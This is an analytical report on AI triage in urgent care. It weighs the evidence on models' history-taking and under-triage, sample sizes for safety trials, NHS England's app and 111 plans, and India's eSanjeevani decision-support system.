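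In the public half of the test cases, accuracy with the instruction was 58% across all stages and 74% at the final stage, when every fact was available. The final stages contain a different mix of cases, which may explain part of the difference. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that models skip questions because training teaches them to continue the text in front of them, not to notice what is missing. Developers can counter this by telling a model to take a history. The test gave no such instruction, so it shows how general chatbots behave by default, and a purpose-built triage service should do better.

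In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) told models to take a history from simulated patients based on real emergency department records, and let each model ask ten questions. GPT-5.6 drew out 66% of the facts the patient could have reported and Claude Fable 5 drew out 64%. A small medical model, MedGemma-1.5-4B, drew out 68%, so the stronger general models were not better at questioning. Every model then used the same finished transcripts to assign each patient one of five urgency levels. Claude Fable 5 matched the hospital's recorded levels best overall, but it rated 41% of patients as less urgent than the hospital had. GPT-5.6 did so for 37%.

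For a human comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits in which nurses mis-triaged 32.2% of patients and under-triaged 3.3%. That 3.3% can't be compared directly with the models' figure of about 40%. The nurses had seen their patients, and the study used its own definition of error. The models had only a transcript and were marked wrong whenever they disagreed with the recorded triage level. It would take a much fairer test to show how far the models are behind nurses.

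Level 2 would be much safer if models reliably reported low confidence when they were likely to be wrong, because those cases could then go to a nurse. The evidence is mixed. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they badly under-triaged someone than when they were right, but most of the open models with enough such errors to compare did not. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots missed, so a service that relied on stated confidence would not have passed any of the 23 to a person.

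GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 appear to be the newest models with published triage results, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger ones since. The newer models may well judge written cases better, given how fast models have improved in other areas, but it is harder to guess whether they ask better questions.

### Real people using AI

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford that found a very large gap between what AI models know and what patients get out of them. The study gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, some of whom had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. On their own, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than a control group without AI.

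All three models are several generations old, and the participants were acting out a scenario instead of describing their own pain. The 94.9% figure is also for naming the condition, whereas triage only has to find the right level of care. Still, the result undermines any safety case that rests on a model's score alone. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* makes the same distinction, requiring the advice to be accurate and also to improve the user's decision.

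*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that the problem starts before the model begins to reason. Written test cases contain the facts that matter because a doctor chose them. Real patients don't know which facts matter, so doctors take a history to find out. In an old outpatient study that the paper cites, the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. AI that takes a poor history therefore lacks most of the information a doctor would have used.

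The best evidence that AI can take a good history from real patients comes from a Boston clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted by text with AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE keeps a running summary and lists possible diagnoses and the information it still lacks. It shows the patient its summary to correct before it offers any diagnosis. The doctor received the transcript before the visit.

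A doctor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. Supervisors spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care and once to correct a date. Ninety-eight of the patients went on to their appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of them, and its first choice was right for 56%. Doctors who did not know whether AMIE or the clinic's staff had done the work rated the two about equally on diagnoses and the safety of their plans, but found the staff's plans more practical and better value.

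This strongly supports Level 1 but provides little evidence about Level 2. Clinic staff ruled out emergencies before anyone joined the study, so AMIE had almost no chance to miss one. The sample is also small. If 3% of conversations had a problem serious enough to stop them, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. At the volume of NHS 111, 3% would be more than half a million conversations a year.

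The Boston study also shows how Level 1 can slip towards Level 2 without anyone deciding it should. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to look at the AI's transcript or summary. This did little harm there, because they were about to see the patient anyway. In a service where the clinician's only task is to check the AI's summary, an unread summary means no clinician has reviewed the case.

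### What one percentage point means at NHS 111

In the year to March 2026, NHS England recorded 2,089,700 ambulance dispositions and 1,238,600 for a major emergency department, together about 3.33 million. The other 14.2 million callers got something less urgent. If AI handled all of these calls, then:

- each percentage point of under-triage among the 3.33 million would send about 33,000 people a year to less urgent care, or 91 a day;
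- each percentage point of over-triage among the 14.2 million would mean about 142,000 extra emergency visits a year, or 390 a day, if everyone followed the advice.

Because the less urgent group is so much larger, a setting that cut under-triage by one point and raised over-triage by one point would cause about four unnecessary visits for each emergency it caught, which many people would accept. If the same cut in under-triage raised over-triage by five points, it would cause 21 unnecessary visits for each emergency caught, and emergency departments would have to see 711,000 more patients a year.

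These sums treat NHS 111's dispositions as the patients' true needs, but the two can differ. If NHS 111 sent an ambulance to someone with a strained muscle, an AI that chose a GP appointment instead would count as under-triaging while making the right decision. The comparison also hides any emergencies that NHS 111 missed. If one in 200 of the 14.2 million had a real emergency, the present service would be missing about 71,000 people a year, and an AI that found them would appear to be over-triaging. Agreement with past dispositions is therefore a poor test of safety, although it is the cheapest one for a supplier to run. The sums show how much each point matters, but to know how many points an AI would gain or lose, a service has to find out what happened to the patients.

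### Languages, voices and children

Most of this evidence comes from adults typing in English, or from written cases that imitate them. Brodeur and colleagues accepted only adults whose main language was English and who could use a computer or other device instead of a mobile phone, and they excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Their patients were younger than usual for the clinic, where people over 60 make more than half of urgent visits. Many callers to a public service would fail at least one of these conditions, and in rural India or Malawi most would.

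Language matters most when the AI identifies symptoms from a caller's words. A caller who describes chest pain as "gas" may get the questions for indigestion, and a literal translation can lose the difference between numbness and weakness. If the system treats unmentioned symptoms as absent, it records a phrase it doesn't understand as a "no". It would repeat the error with everyone who speaks that dialect, because they use the same phrase. This problem may not show up in an overall accuracy figure. If a service misses 2% of emergencies among the nine-tenths of callers who speak its main language and 10% among the rest, its overall miss rate is still only 2.8%.

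Voice calls add the risk that speech recognition mishears a word, and on a bad line "can't breathe" sounds much like "can breathe". Transcription also removes the gasping that might have alarmed a call handler, though a model that listens to the audio directly could in principle use it. Zhu and colleagues mention one benchmark, TriageSim, that tests models on speech as well as text, but a hotline would need results from its own callers on its own phone lines.

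The safety of AI triage for children needs separate evidence because a parent usually describes the symptoms and the warning signs differ. A baby who is floppy or feeding badly can be seriously ill without any symptom an adult patient would report. The guidelines behind the system that scored 95% cover only adults. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) lists children's care among the subjects that its team evaluating ChatGPT Health still plans to study. NHS 111 advisors working alone rarely recommend home care for a child, so AI could relieve a lot of pressure there, but only if it can reassure parents as safely as a nurse can.

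### What would justify a move to Level 2

A service already at Level 1 can collect much of the missing evidence without exposing anyone to an unchecked answer. It can have the AI record its disposition before a clinician sees the case, keep that disposition hidden from the clinician, who might otherwise simply agree with it, and later compare both decisions with what happened to the patient. Hospital admissions, deaths and later diagnoses are a better standard than the clinician's decision, because clinicians at NHS 111 lowered the urgency of some very sick callers.

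The comparison has to include enough real emergencies. Suppose that staff miss 5% of them and the service wants to be confident that the AI misses no more than 6%. For two separate groups of patients, a standard formula gives the number of emergencies needed in each:

n = 10.5 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the miss rate (0.05) and d is the largest difference the service will accept (0.01). The factor 10.5 allows a 2.5% chance of passing an AI that is one percentage point worse than staff and a 90% chance of passing one that is equally good. Each group needs about 10,000 emergencies. If one caller in twenty has an emergency, the two groups together need 400,000 callers, which NHS 111 handles in a little over eight days. Comparing AI and staff decisions on the same patients would usually require fewer. If staff miss far more than 5% of emergencies, each group needs more, about 52,000 emergencies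 at a miss rate near 50%.

So a national service has more than enough patients, and following them up takes the most time. Sexton and colleagues have already matched NHS 111 calls to emergency department records, and six to eight weeks of follow-up was enough for the Dutch chest-pain study and the one in Boston. A service with data agreements in place could have a first answer within months. Smaller services would need much longer or have to accept a wider margin.

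A service can't learn from hidden dispositions whether patients understand the advice and act on it, which is where the Oxford participants went wrong. To find out, it has to give some patients the AI's answer. It could begin with complaints that are rarely dangerous, assign patients at random to the AI or to staff, and phone everyone in both groups a few days later. Those calls matter most for people told to stay at home, because otherwise the service hears only from the ones who come back. The service should analyze results separately for each language, for children and for phone callers, and keep any group with too few patients to judge at Level 1.

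Little of the current research will fill this gap. The evaluation by Shaw and colleagues should finish by the end of January 2027, but it relies on interviews, workshops and reviews of existing work, so it is unlikely to produce a miss rate. Penda Health's study in Kenya tested AI that advised clinicians, so it cannot show what happens when AI answers patients directly.

Even a good trial's results would apply only to the version tested. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of performance, and a doctor still watched every conversation. A Level 2 service would have no doctor watching, and its supplier will want to change models at least once a year. Before each change, the service would need to test the new model on a fixed set of difficult cases. Fraile Navarro and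 colleagues recommend scripting the patient's replies in such tests, so that the model can ask its questions before anyone scores its answer. After each change, the service would also have to hold back some of the new model's answers for clinicians to check, so it would need to keep enough clinicians to do this.

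## NHS 111 and the NHS App in England

England has enough callers to compare AI with staff in this way, and AI triage in the NHS App is due by April 2028. But the trials are taking place in GP surgeries, while NHS 111 still relies on call handlers and fixed rules. The 111 figures partly explain why AI is starting elsewhere.

### Where 111 callers wait now

In the year to March 2026, NHS 111 received 19.9 million calls and answered 18.6 million of them, after an average of 54 seconds, according to NHS England. Callers abandoned about 3%, or about 51,000 a month. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants every citizen to have an "AI Navigation Assistant", bases part of its case on older figures, from when callers waited more than three minutes on average and abandoned more than 200,000 calls a month. High turnover among call handlers still costs money, but most callers get through quickly.

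Clinicians' time is the scarcer resource. Nurses and other clinicians assessed 7.8 million calls, 45% of those triaged. Saving one minute on each would free about 131,000 hours of clinician time a year, while answering the phone faster would not free any. Level 1 AI might save that minute by taking a fuller history before the nurse calls back, without making any decisions itself.

Many callers then face another wait. NHS 111 told 7.5 million people to contact primary care, but it booked only 3.7 million appointments of any kind, 1.35 million of them at GP practices or their shared access hubs. Even if every booking had gone to one of these callers, half of them would have finished the call without an appointment. Some would then have had to phone their own surgery, where the queue is longest at 8am. According to The Next Web, Labour promised to end that 8am scramble in its 2024 manifesto.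 Ministers have much less to gain from replacing 111's call handlers, because 81% of its users are very or fairly satisfied.

The stronger criticism of 111 is about where it sends people. The Tony Blair Institute reports that only half of callers in London follow the advice, and that more than one in ten in England go to an emergency department after being told to try primary care or self-care. It also argues that NHS Pathways collects too little information about callers' existing illnesses. AI with access to medical records could fix that, but people may be just as ready to ignore advice from an app.

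### Earlier attempts to move callers off the phone

People can also use NHS 111 online, the fixed-rule service at Level 0, in the NHS App, and some can book a callback from a nurse, according to the NHS. In June 2026, online assessments made up about a third of the online and phone total, assuming phone triage ran at the previous year's average. Leaked proposals had forecast that the online service would reach that share by 2020, according to IT Pro's *NHS 111 calls 'to be handled by robots within two years'*. But a study cited by the Tony Blair Institute found that introducing 111 online had little effect on the number of phone calls.

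In 2017 the NHS tried something closer to Level 2 in north London, an area with more than a million patients. IBTimes UK's *NHS chatbots could replace human phone operators* reported that people there who dialled 111 would hear a prompt to try an app from Babylon, a private health company. If they agreed, they typed in their symptoms and a chatbot decided how urgent the problem was and what they should do. Like many symptom checkers, the app worked with probabilities, according to Bdaily (2017).

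Babylon claimed that its process was almost 12 times quicker than the helpline, where each call cost between £12 and £16. At those prices, the calls that NHS 111 answered in 2025/26 would cost £223 million to £297 million, so diverting even a tenth of them would save more than £20 million a year before the cost of the app. There would be no saving when someone used the app and then phoned anyway.

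Chaand Nagpaul, who chaired the BMA's GP committee, objected that without a trained professional, the system could send more people to GPs and emergency departments unnecessarily, or miss serious conditions. Making the conversation faster or cheaper would not have resolved either problem. Babylon later collapsed, and its chatbot never became the national route into 111.

### The Sussex trial and the 29% figure

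The AI tool now planned for the NHS App comes from the government's 10 Year Health Plan of July 2025, which called it "My NHS GP". It was meant to ask follow-up questions about non-urgent problems and give personalised guidance. In Pulse's *'GP in your pocket' AI function necessary to meet patient demand*, Liz Clow, NHS England's director of digital products, defended the tool in March 2026, saying "the money isn't there" to meet demand in the old ways. She said the pilot involved a couple of practices that were already buying AI triage.

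Clow and her colleague Rachel Hope wrote that 40% of people who go to a GP or an emergency department could be served elsewhere. The Tony Blair Institute gives almost 40% for emergency departments but only one in six for GP appointments. Because GP appointments are far more numerous, its combined figure would be much lower than 40%. The institute estimates that AI navigation could free 29 million GP appointments a year across the UK. Even if all of them were in England, that would be about 7% of the English total.

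The published result comes from Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural Sussex practice with 23,000 patients at four sites. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* reports a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone, with patient satisfaction maintained. According to Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, NHS England has not said how many patients used the tool, whether they simply moved from the phone to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell. NHS England has also published no count of missed emergencies or unnecessary referrals.

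An app can shorten a phone queue by 29% even if few people use it. In the earlier example of a morning rush, diverting about 8% of callers would cut the 10am backlog by that much. If Wealden Ridge's patients phone as often as the national average, they make about 550 calls on a working day, about 150 of them between 8am and 10am. The tool could then have produced the whole effect by taking about a dozen calls each morning, but so could an extra receptionist answering the phones.

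Whether the practice gained from those dozen patients depends on which staff handled their requests and how long it took. A GP may need less time for a good summary than a receptionist needs for a call, but GP time is scarcer. Easier access may also have brought in new requests, as online forms seem to have done elsewhere.

The practice was also too small to show quickly whether the tool was safe. The comparison in the previous section needed about 10,000 emergencies in each group. Even if all of Wealden Ridge's calls had gone through the tool and one in twenty had been an emergency, which is high for a GP surgery, reaching that number would have taken about 17 months. On the same assumptions, a trial covering 200,000 patients could reach it in two months, or in 20 months if patients made a tenth of their contacts through the tool. The planned expansion could therefore provide the missing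 evidence before April 2028 if NHS England records what happens to patients afterwards.

A separate study at the same partnership will assess the benefits more fully. The University of Oxford and the triage company Visiba have £709,630 of public research money to test an AI system there from March 2026 to August 2027. Patients describe their symptoms in a text chat opened from the NHS App. The system adds a score for the complexity of their medical history and sends a summary to the clinical team, a process that takes under three minutes, according to the university's project page. The researchers will measure waiting times for same-day care, continuity of care, value for money and people's experience of the system. None of these measures would show how often the AI misses an emergency.

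### From 200,000 patients to everyone

NHS England's timetable leaves most of the expansion until the end. In March 2026 the health minister Zubir Ahmed told parliament that the app's AI triage was running in one area and would reach three more by the end of March 2027. The July announcement set a target of more than 200,000 patients within 12 months, all of them in London according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits*. After those 12 months, NHS England would have about nine months to reach everyone else.

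NHS England's *NHS App Roadmap* says 13 million people make up 88% of the app's active users, which implies a total of roughly 15 million. Availability would have to grow more than seventyfold between July 2027 and April 2028. The roadmap, last edited on 22 July 2026, is also more tentative than the announcement. It lists the London trial as current work and says NHS England is "exploring ways to scale" AI-assisted triage to the whole of England.

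Growth on that scale is still possible, because the app does not need a new connection to every surgery. Patients already use it for about 3.5 million visits a month to services where they can ask their GP about a health problem. If NHS England can add AI to those services or offer the new tool beside them, availability could rise very quickly, though use would rise more slowly. Pulse reported that in a Health Foundation survey of 8,000 patients and 2,000 NHS staff, 49% of respondents said they would use My NHS GP.

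### Does a clinician look first?

Official accounts of the tool disagree on whether a clinician will review the AI's decisions, which is the difference between Level 1 and Level 2. In October 2025 Ahmed told parliament that the AI would assess symptoms and guide patients to self-care, an appointment or other help, and he did not mention a clinician. Clow and Hope promised clinical review in May 2026, but the July announcement still allowed for a tool that directs some patients itself.

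After the July announcement, HTN reported the NHS Transformation Directorate's much more specific account of the Sussex trial. The app asks the patient questions, sometimes requests photos, and writes a summary to help the clinician diagnose and prioritise the case. A clinician reviews the summary before the patient gets a call or text about what to do next. Ragu Rajan, the senior GP partner at Wealden Ridge, said that the AI had not replaced the doctors' judgement.

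The Sussex tool was therefore almost certainly at Level 1, and the London version probably is too. It is unclear what level the national tool will be at in April 2028. "Directs" may be shorthand for what happens after a clinician has reviewed the case, or NHS England may plan to answer simple cases automatically and pass on the rest. The roadmap, the latest official statement, uses the phrase "AI-assisted triage", which fits either reading. Visiba's Hannah Gibson said that automating some pathways for certain groups of patients was possible "in the longer term", which suggests that her company, at least, does not regard it as part of the current work.

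NHS England's own illustration, however, suggests that the app would act without a clinician's review. Clow and Hope present a prototype used by Alex, an invented 39-year-old who stopped smoking six months ago and has had a cough for four weeks. The app asks him some questions, refers him for diagnostic tests and invites him to book them, all within a few minutes. A clinician could hardly review many such cases that fast. The referral is cautious, since a persistent cough in someone who used to smoke can be a sign of lung cancer. The dangerous error would be to send Alex to a pharmacist instead, and in a process this quick nobody would be there to stop it.

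The review also takes up clinicians' time, which is a practical reason to drop it. GP practices received 9.9 million online requests in June 2026. Spending one minute reading each would occupy about 1,000 clinicians full-time, and spending three minutes would occupy about 3,000, equivalent to a tenth of the fully qualified GPs in English practices. An AI summary might shorten the reading, but only Level 2 removes it.

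Outsiders could use timestamps to tell whether a clinician read a case before the patient got advice. If a patient answers the questions at 11pm on a Sunday and is told two minutes later to see a pharmacist, no clinician has read the case. NHS England could publish the share of patients who are told what to do next before anyone opens their summary.

### AI that already books GP appointments

Level 2 may already have reached English general practice through tools that surgeries buy for themselves. Rapid Health's Smart Triage has run on GP websites since 2023, and more than 200 practices and local networks use it. It now lets over a million patients book appointments directly in the NHS App, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* reports that patients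 who need an appointment are offered an average of 61 slots and typically pick one three to seven days away.

The Tony Blair Institute cites a study in which Smart Triage allocated 91% of appointments without staff. Waits fell from 11 days to three, and calls at peak hours fell by 47%. A clinician eventually sees these patients, but giving someone an appointment several days away is already a decision about how soon they need care. If the software lets someone with a dangerous symptom book that appointment and nobody checks, that is under-triage at Level 2. The 91% figure is hard to reconcile with Shaw and colleagues, who described human review as still in place in May 2026. Both could be correct if staff can check bookings after the software has made them, or if the part that sets the urgency follows fixed rules and so belongs at Level 0.

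Other suppliers openly sell autonomous triage. GP Triage (2026), a document on the government's digital marketplace, offers practices an AI engine that asks follow-up questions about a request, rates its urgency and can book the patient in. One of its selling points is that clinicians no longer have to triage every request. A surgery could therefore adopt Level 2 without waiting for the national tool, though the listing does not show that any practice has switched the feature on.

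These tools still cover few people. A million patients is less than 2% of those registered with English practices, so Smart Triage alone could not meet the 10% threshold in the sample forecast. But national policy encourages automation. NHS planning guidance sets a target for 95% of GP appointments that follow triage to be available through the app by 2028/29, according to Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App*. A practice can meet that target with human triage, but it has less reason to keep staff doing triage once booking is automatic.

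### AI on the phone lines

NHS England has not announced a trial of AI triage on the 111 phone line. The clearest sign of its interest is *NHS Urgent & Emergency Care (UEC) Managed Telephony Services* (2026), a February notice in which it asked suppliers for ideas. The notice includes automating 111 "call flows" with natural language processing (software that interprets what callers say). This could involve only asking people why they are calling and connecting them to the right team. The notice does not commit NHS England to anything, and its illustrative contracts would start in January 2029.

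In the control room for London's 999 emergency line, senior paramedics assess patients by phone while AI software transcribes the conversation and writes the notes (London Ambulance Service). The software saves clinicians time once a person has answered the call, but it does not question patients or decide what care they get next.

Scotland has gone further. NHS 24, which runs the Scottish 111 service and handles about two million calls a year, has introduced software that helps call handlers assess symptoms and direct patients to care. *Upgrading mission-critical services with AI, without causing disruption* (IT Pro, 2026) calls it an AI-powered clinical reasoning engine but leaves unclear how much of it is machine-learned. Callers still speak to a person first, so the engine supports decisions but is not the first point of contact.

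NHS 24 replaced its whole system at once, and its chief information officer, Ann-Marie Gallacher, said global internet outages stopped her team "in our tracks" during the work. A GP surgery can ask patients to phone if its app fails, but a national urgent-care line has no comparable fallback, so it needs spare staff or a second system from the first day.

AI could also reach 111 callers without speaking to them. Visiba has a product that uses voice recognition to pick out suitable callers and sends them a link to enter their symptoms online. A clinician then makes the final decision. Like Babylon's prompt in 2017, the product turns a phone call into an app session. If 111 did this, the AI's share of first contacts could grow while the number of calls stayed the same, so a forecast would have to count contacts by where the questioning takes place.

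### The objections and the promise of other routes

The main professional bodies do not reject AI triage outright. Before the 10 Year Health Plan came out, Kamila Hawthorne, then chair of the Royal College of GPs, said that AI in the app could be useful, but that any AI used to aid diagnosis must be evidence-based and "rigorously evaluated" before patients use it (RCGP). One unpublished trial at one practice does not meet that condition. By the time the Oxford study is due to end, eight months before the national deadline, NHS England will already have chosen suppliers and signed up practices.

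Lynn Woolsey of the Royal College of Nursing warned of "overly optimistic assessments" of AI's productivity benefits and said that staff must not end up correcting flawed work (Digital Health Insights). She was speaking about the whole technology programme, including the tools that write clinical notes, but her concern also applies to triage at Level 1, where a clinician who distrusts a summary has to question the patient again. GPs already do some of this correcting when patients have used private chatbots. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, has said that GPs increasingly begin consultations by correcting wrong information that AI gave the patient.

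*Chapter 7* of a government-published report on the future of the NHS describes a public summit whose participants questioned a system that gives coordinated care to people with complex needs but sends mostly healthy people with the same symptoms to a pharmacist. They worried that the pharmacist might miss something serious. They accepted triage through the app, assuming that patients would have a choice. Pritesh Mistry of the King's Fund, a health think tank, said the NHS must not exclude people who cannot use digital services.

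NHS England replies that patients can keep contacting their practice in the traditional ways, and the minister Karin Smyth told parliament in 2025 that digital tools should be part of a wider offer. This answers the fear of exclusion better than it answers the other concerns. It doesn't make the app safer for the people who use it, and keeping phone lines open helps patients only if practices answer their calls. Phone waits could shorten as app users leave the queue, or lengthen if practices move receptionists to online requests. Publishing phone waits and health outcomes separately for patients who never use the app would show which is happening.

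Patients who phone the surgery may also go through the AI. In the Oxford study, a trained receptionist will navigate the system for people who cannot use the app, but the AI will still choose the questions and write the summary. If practices everywhere worked this way and dropped the clinical review, AI triage could become the default at Level 3 even with every traditional route still open.

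## eSanjeevani and state helplines in India

In some 250,000 teleconsultations a day in India, a health worker enters the patient's symptoms in a form, and a machine-learned model already suggests diagnoses to the doctor. If the government wanted AI to question patients too, it could start by changing that form. It has much less reason to remove the health worker, who costs little, can examine the patient and treats most people without calling a doctor.

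### One consultation through a health centre

Suppose a woman who has had a fever for four days goes to a village health centre and sees a Community Health Officer. Scroll.in's *The numbers don't tell the real story* describes these officers as nurses with a six-month bridge course and permission to prescribe basic medicines. The officer examines her and may treat her there. *Adoption and utilization of India's eSanjeevani national telemedicine service* (Sood, Lal and colleagues, 2025) explains that the officer is meant to set up a teleconsultation only if the patient needs further medical input.

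In that case, the officer opens the form on eSanjeevani. MIT Solve's *Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for eSanjeevani*, a 2023 account by the developer Wadhwani AI, uses fever as its example. When the officer enters fever, the form shows questions about how long it has lasted, how it began and what other symptoms the patient has. Medical professionals wrote the questions, and fixed rules decide which comes next. The model then scores the possible diagnoses, and a doctor at a larger hospital sees the top few in order. The doctor talks to the woman by video and decides whether to treat her remotely or refer her to a higher level of care.

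A patient who uses the service from home does the officer's part herself. She registers online, fills in a short intake form, chooses an outpatient department and waits in a virtual queue for a video call. Nobody takes her temperature or notices that she looks ill before the doctor joins the call.

Few people use this second route. Patients had about 1.26 million consultations from home in the first nine months of 2023, according to figures from Sood and colleagues. That was about 4,600 a day, or roughly 2% of the service's traffic at the time. Use varies widely between states. By September 2023, a quarter of Karnataka's teleconsultations had come from home, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in Andhra Pradesh, the busiest state.

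### Half a billion consultations

eSanjeevani passed 500 million consultations on 15 September 2026, according to IANS's *India's 'eSanjeevani' crosses 50 crore teleconsultations* (2026). It connects more than 142,000 local centres to 19,473 hubs, the hospitals where the doctors sit, and also runs 901 online outpatient departments. The health ministry puts its daily volume at 250,000 to 300,000 consultations.

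That averages only about two teleconsultations per centre per day. One health officer in Gujarat told Scroll.in that she sees 25 to 30 patients a day, so an officer with her caseload would treat nearly all of them without a doctor.

Growth has also slowed. The published totals imply an average of about 340,000 consultations a day between October 2023 and late November 2025, but about 236,000 a day from then until September 2026. The second figure is below the ministry's range, perhaps because that range covers working days while the average includes Sundays and holidays.

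The ministry has also linked eSanjeevani to 112, India's emergency number, a link that any AI triage service would need. So far the ministry has described the aim as better coordination between emergency services and remote doctors, which does not go as far as letting software send an ambulance.

### What the AI does and how well it works

The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026) reports more than 282 million consultations since April 2023 that used the AI's suggested diagnoses. *Smarter Telemedicine Consultations*, by the developer Wadhwani AI, gives 234 million since March 2023. eSanjeevani handled roughly 350 million consultations from March 2023 to February 2026, when the strategy was published, so the AI made suggestions in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of them. Neither count shows how often doctors read the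 suggestions or changed a decision because of them.

The model covers 31 diagnoses. If some other disease is causing the woman's fever, the model cannot show the doctor the correct diagnosis, and a list of plausible alternatives could distract a hurried doctor. The developers added rules that make the system show nothing when it might be wrong, because they considered no output better than a wrong one.

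eSanjeevani cannot be above Level 1, because every patient is supposed to reach a doctor. It only just reaches Level 1, because the officer and the fixed rules take the history and the machine-learned model runs after the questions are over. The system's closest function to triage is recommending which hospital department the patient should consult. *AI Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for Teleconsultations in eSanjeevani*, a study by a government AI centre, reports that the system does this on both routes. A bad recommendation could put a patient with heart trouble in the queue for a stomach specialist, although she would still speak to a doctor.

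According to the same study, the team built the system from 64 million old consultations, extracting 220,000 records that matched a standard medical vocabulary. These contained 29,000 different symptoms, which the team reduced to 115 and later expanded to 300. Clinicians checked the symptoms, the order of the questions and the suggested diagnoses. The abstract reports better diagnostic precision and smoother triage but gives no figures for either.

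That is thin evidence for a system used in hundreds of millions of consultations. In 2023, Wadhwani AI planned a study comparing results before and after the form's introduction. Its proposed measures included how many forms staff completed, how many errors they made and how long each form took, but not whether patients got the right diagnosis. Sood and colleagues, several of whom work for the state-owned body that built eSanjeevani, did not assess patients' outcomes either.

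*Design and Internal Validation of an AI‐Assisted Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS)*, a study of a separate tool for rural Rajasthan, lists the absence of real-time decision support as one of three limits on the quality of eSanjeevani consultations. It cites a total of 150 million consultations, so it may describe the service before the AI was widely used. The other two limits, that doctors see too many patients and can barely examine them, would apply with or without AI.

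eSanjeevani could test its AI cheaply. If it withheld the suggestions from a random 1% of consultations, at least 2,500 patients a day would see an unaided doctor. Staff could phone a sample from each group a week or two later to ask whether they had recovered, needed another doctor or gone to hospital. Within a few months, the ministry would know whether the suggestions help, and for which complaints.

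### When the number of consultations becomes the target

The ministry presents the half-billion total as proof of success. Open Magazine's *eSanjeevani Crosses 50 Crore Consultations, Expands Specialist Care Through AIIMS* (2026) points out that the figure counts consultations, not individual patients. Some of those consultations did little for the patient.

In early 2023, Scroll.in reported from Gujarat and Maharashtra that health workers were registering unnecessary consultations to meet daily targets. Officers in one Gujarat district said they had to log five a day. An officer elsewhere in the state gave a 12-year-old boy a laxative for constipation. The next day she entered his details for a teleconsultation, although he had not come back, and the doctor recommended the same laxative. She said she wanted to check her prescription. Another officer said there was usually no doctor in the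 online consultation room, so staff prescribed a medicine first and spoke to a doctor later so that the consultation would count.

A senior health official in Gujarat denied that the state set targets but agreed that staff were sending patients with simple coughs and colds to eSanjeevani. A recently retired official in Maharashtra said the state had set a target of ten calls a day for each medical officer because the national ministry compared states' numbers. The reporting covers only two states and is nearly four years old, so it cannot show what share of the 500 million consultations were of this kind.

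Only 40 of the 267 government doctors in Nandurbar, a hilly district of Maharashtra, used eSanjeevani regularly. One refused because he had a poor connection and a long line of patients waiting, some of whom had travelled for hours. The only government eye specialist in Anand district saw 200 to 250 people each morning while watching for online calls. He usually told callers to go to hospital because the health workers had no equipment for examining eyes.

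These practices also affect the AI. If an officer fills in the form after choosing the medicine, she may record only the symptoms that fit her choice, and the model will then suggest a diagnosis that appears to confirm it. Developers built the model from records of eSanjeevani's first version, which was in use during many of these consultations, so some of the training data may have the same fault. An AI that correctly identified when an officer didn't need a doctor would also reduce the number of teleconsultations, which would make a state look worse as long as officials judge states by that number.

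### Helplines and chatbots

Many Indian states run a health helpline on the number 104, but their services differ. Odisha's has taken calls since November 2019 and offers advice and counselling on maternal and child health, as well as information about hospitals and blood banks, according to NHM Odisha's *104 Health Help Line*. Ziqitza, the contractor that runs the lines in Odisha and Madhya Pradesh, says in *104 Health Emergency Helpline* that they also help with minor illnesses and mental distress. It claims an average of more than 10,000 calls during the pandemic but doesn't give the period, so the figure can't be used for comparison. In Haryana, callers use 104 to book a doctor's appointment or complain about a service, according to The Tribune's report on the launch, *New toll-free service to ease hospital visits, address plaints*.

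An AI answering the 104 line could therefore be triaging symptoms in one state and booking appointments in another. The work is more uniform at Tele-MANAS, the national mental health line that opened in October 2022, where trained counsellors answer first and pass harder cases to specialists. Starting Level 2 there would be risky, because the chatbots tested on psychiatric emergencies were highly confident about every emergency they missed.

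States have moved faster with chatbots, mostly on WhatsApp, and have limited them to information and administration. Madhya Pradesh launched Suman Sakhi, a chatbot for women's health information, in September 2025 (Lokmat Times, *MP launches AI chatbot 'SUMAN SAKHI' to empower women's health access*, 2025). In Mumbai, a charity working with the city government offers another on pregnancy and infant care. It answers text and voice messages in Hindi and Marathi and had more than 1,300 users when ARMMAN's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-powered Chatbot Launched to Provide 24/7 Health Support to Women* announced it. In August 2026, the city began a three-month pilot of Vaidya AI, which helps residents find clinics and government health schemes (Srivastava, *Mumbai*, 2026).

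Tamil Nadu's Nalam AI, launched on 8 July 2026, comes closer to being a patient's first point of contact with a hospital. *Tamil Nadu Launches Nalam AI, WhatsApp Healthcare Assistant* (Prakash KL, 2026) reports that patients can use it to register and get outpatient tickets for government hospitals in 22 districts. The ticket puts patients in the queue but doesn't rank how urgently they need care, so this is not triage. Once patients are used to getting tickets this way, the state could add questions about symptoms, and the chatbot would then be sorting patients who should come today from those who can wait.

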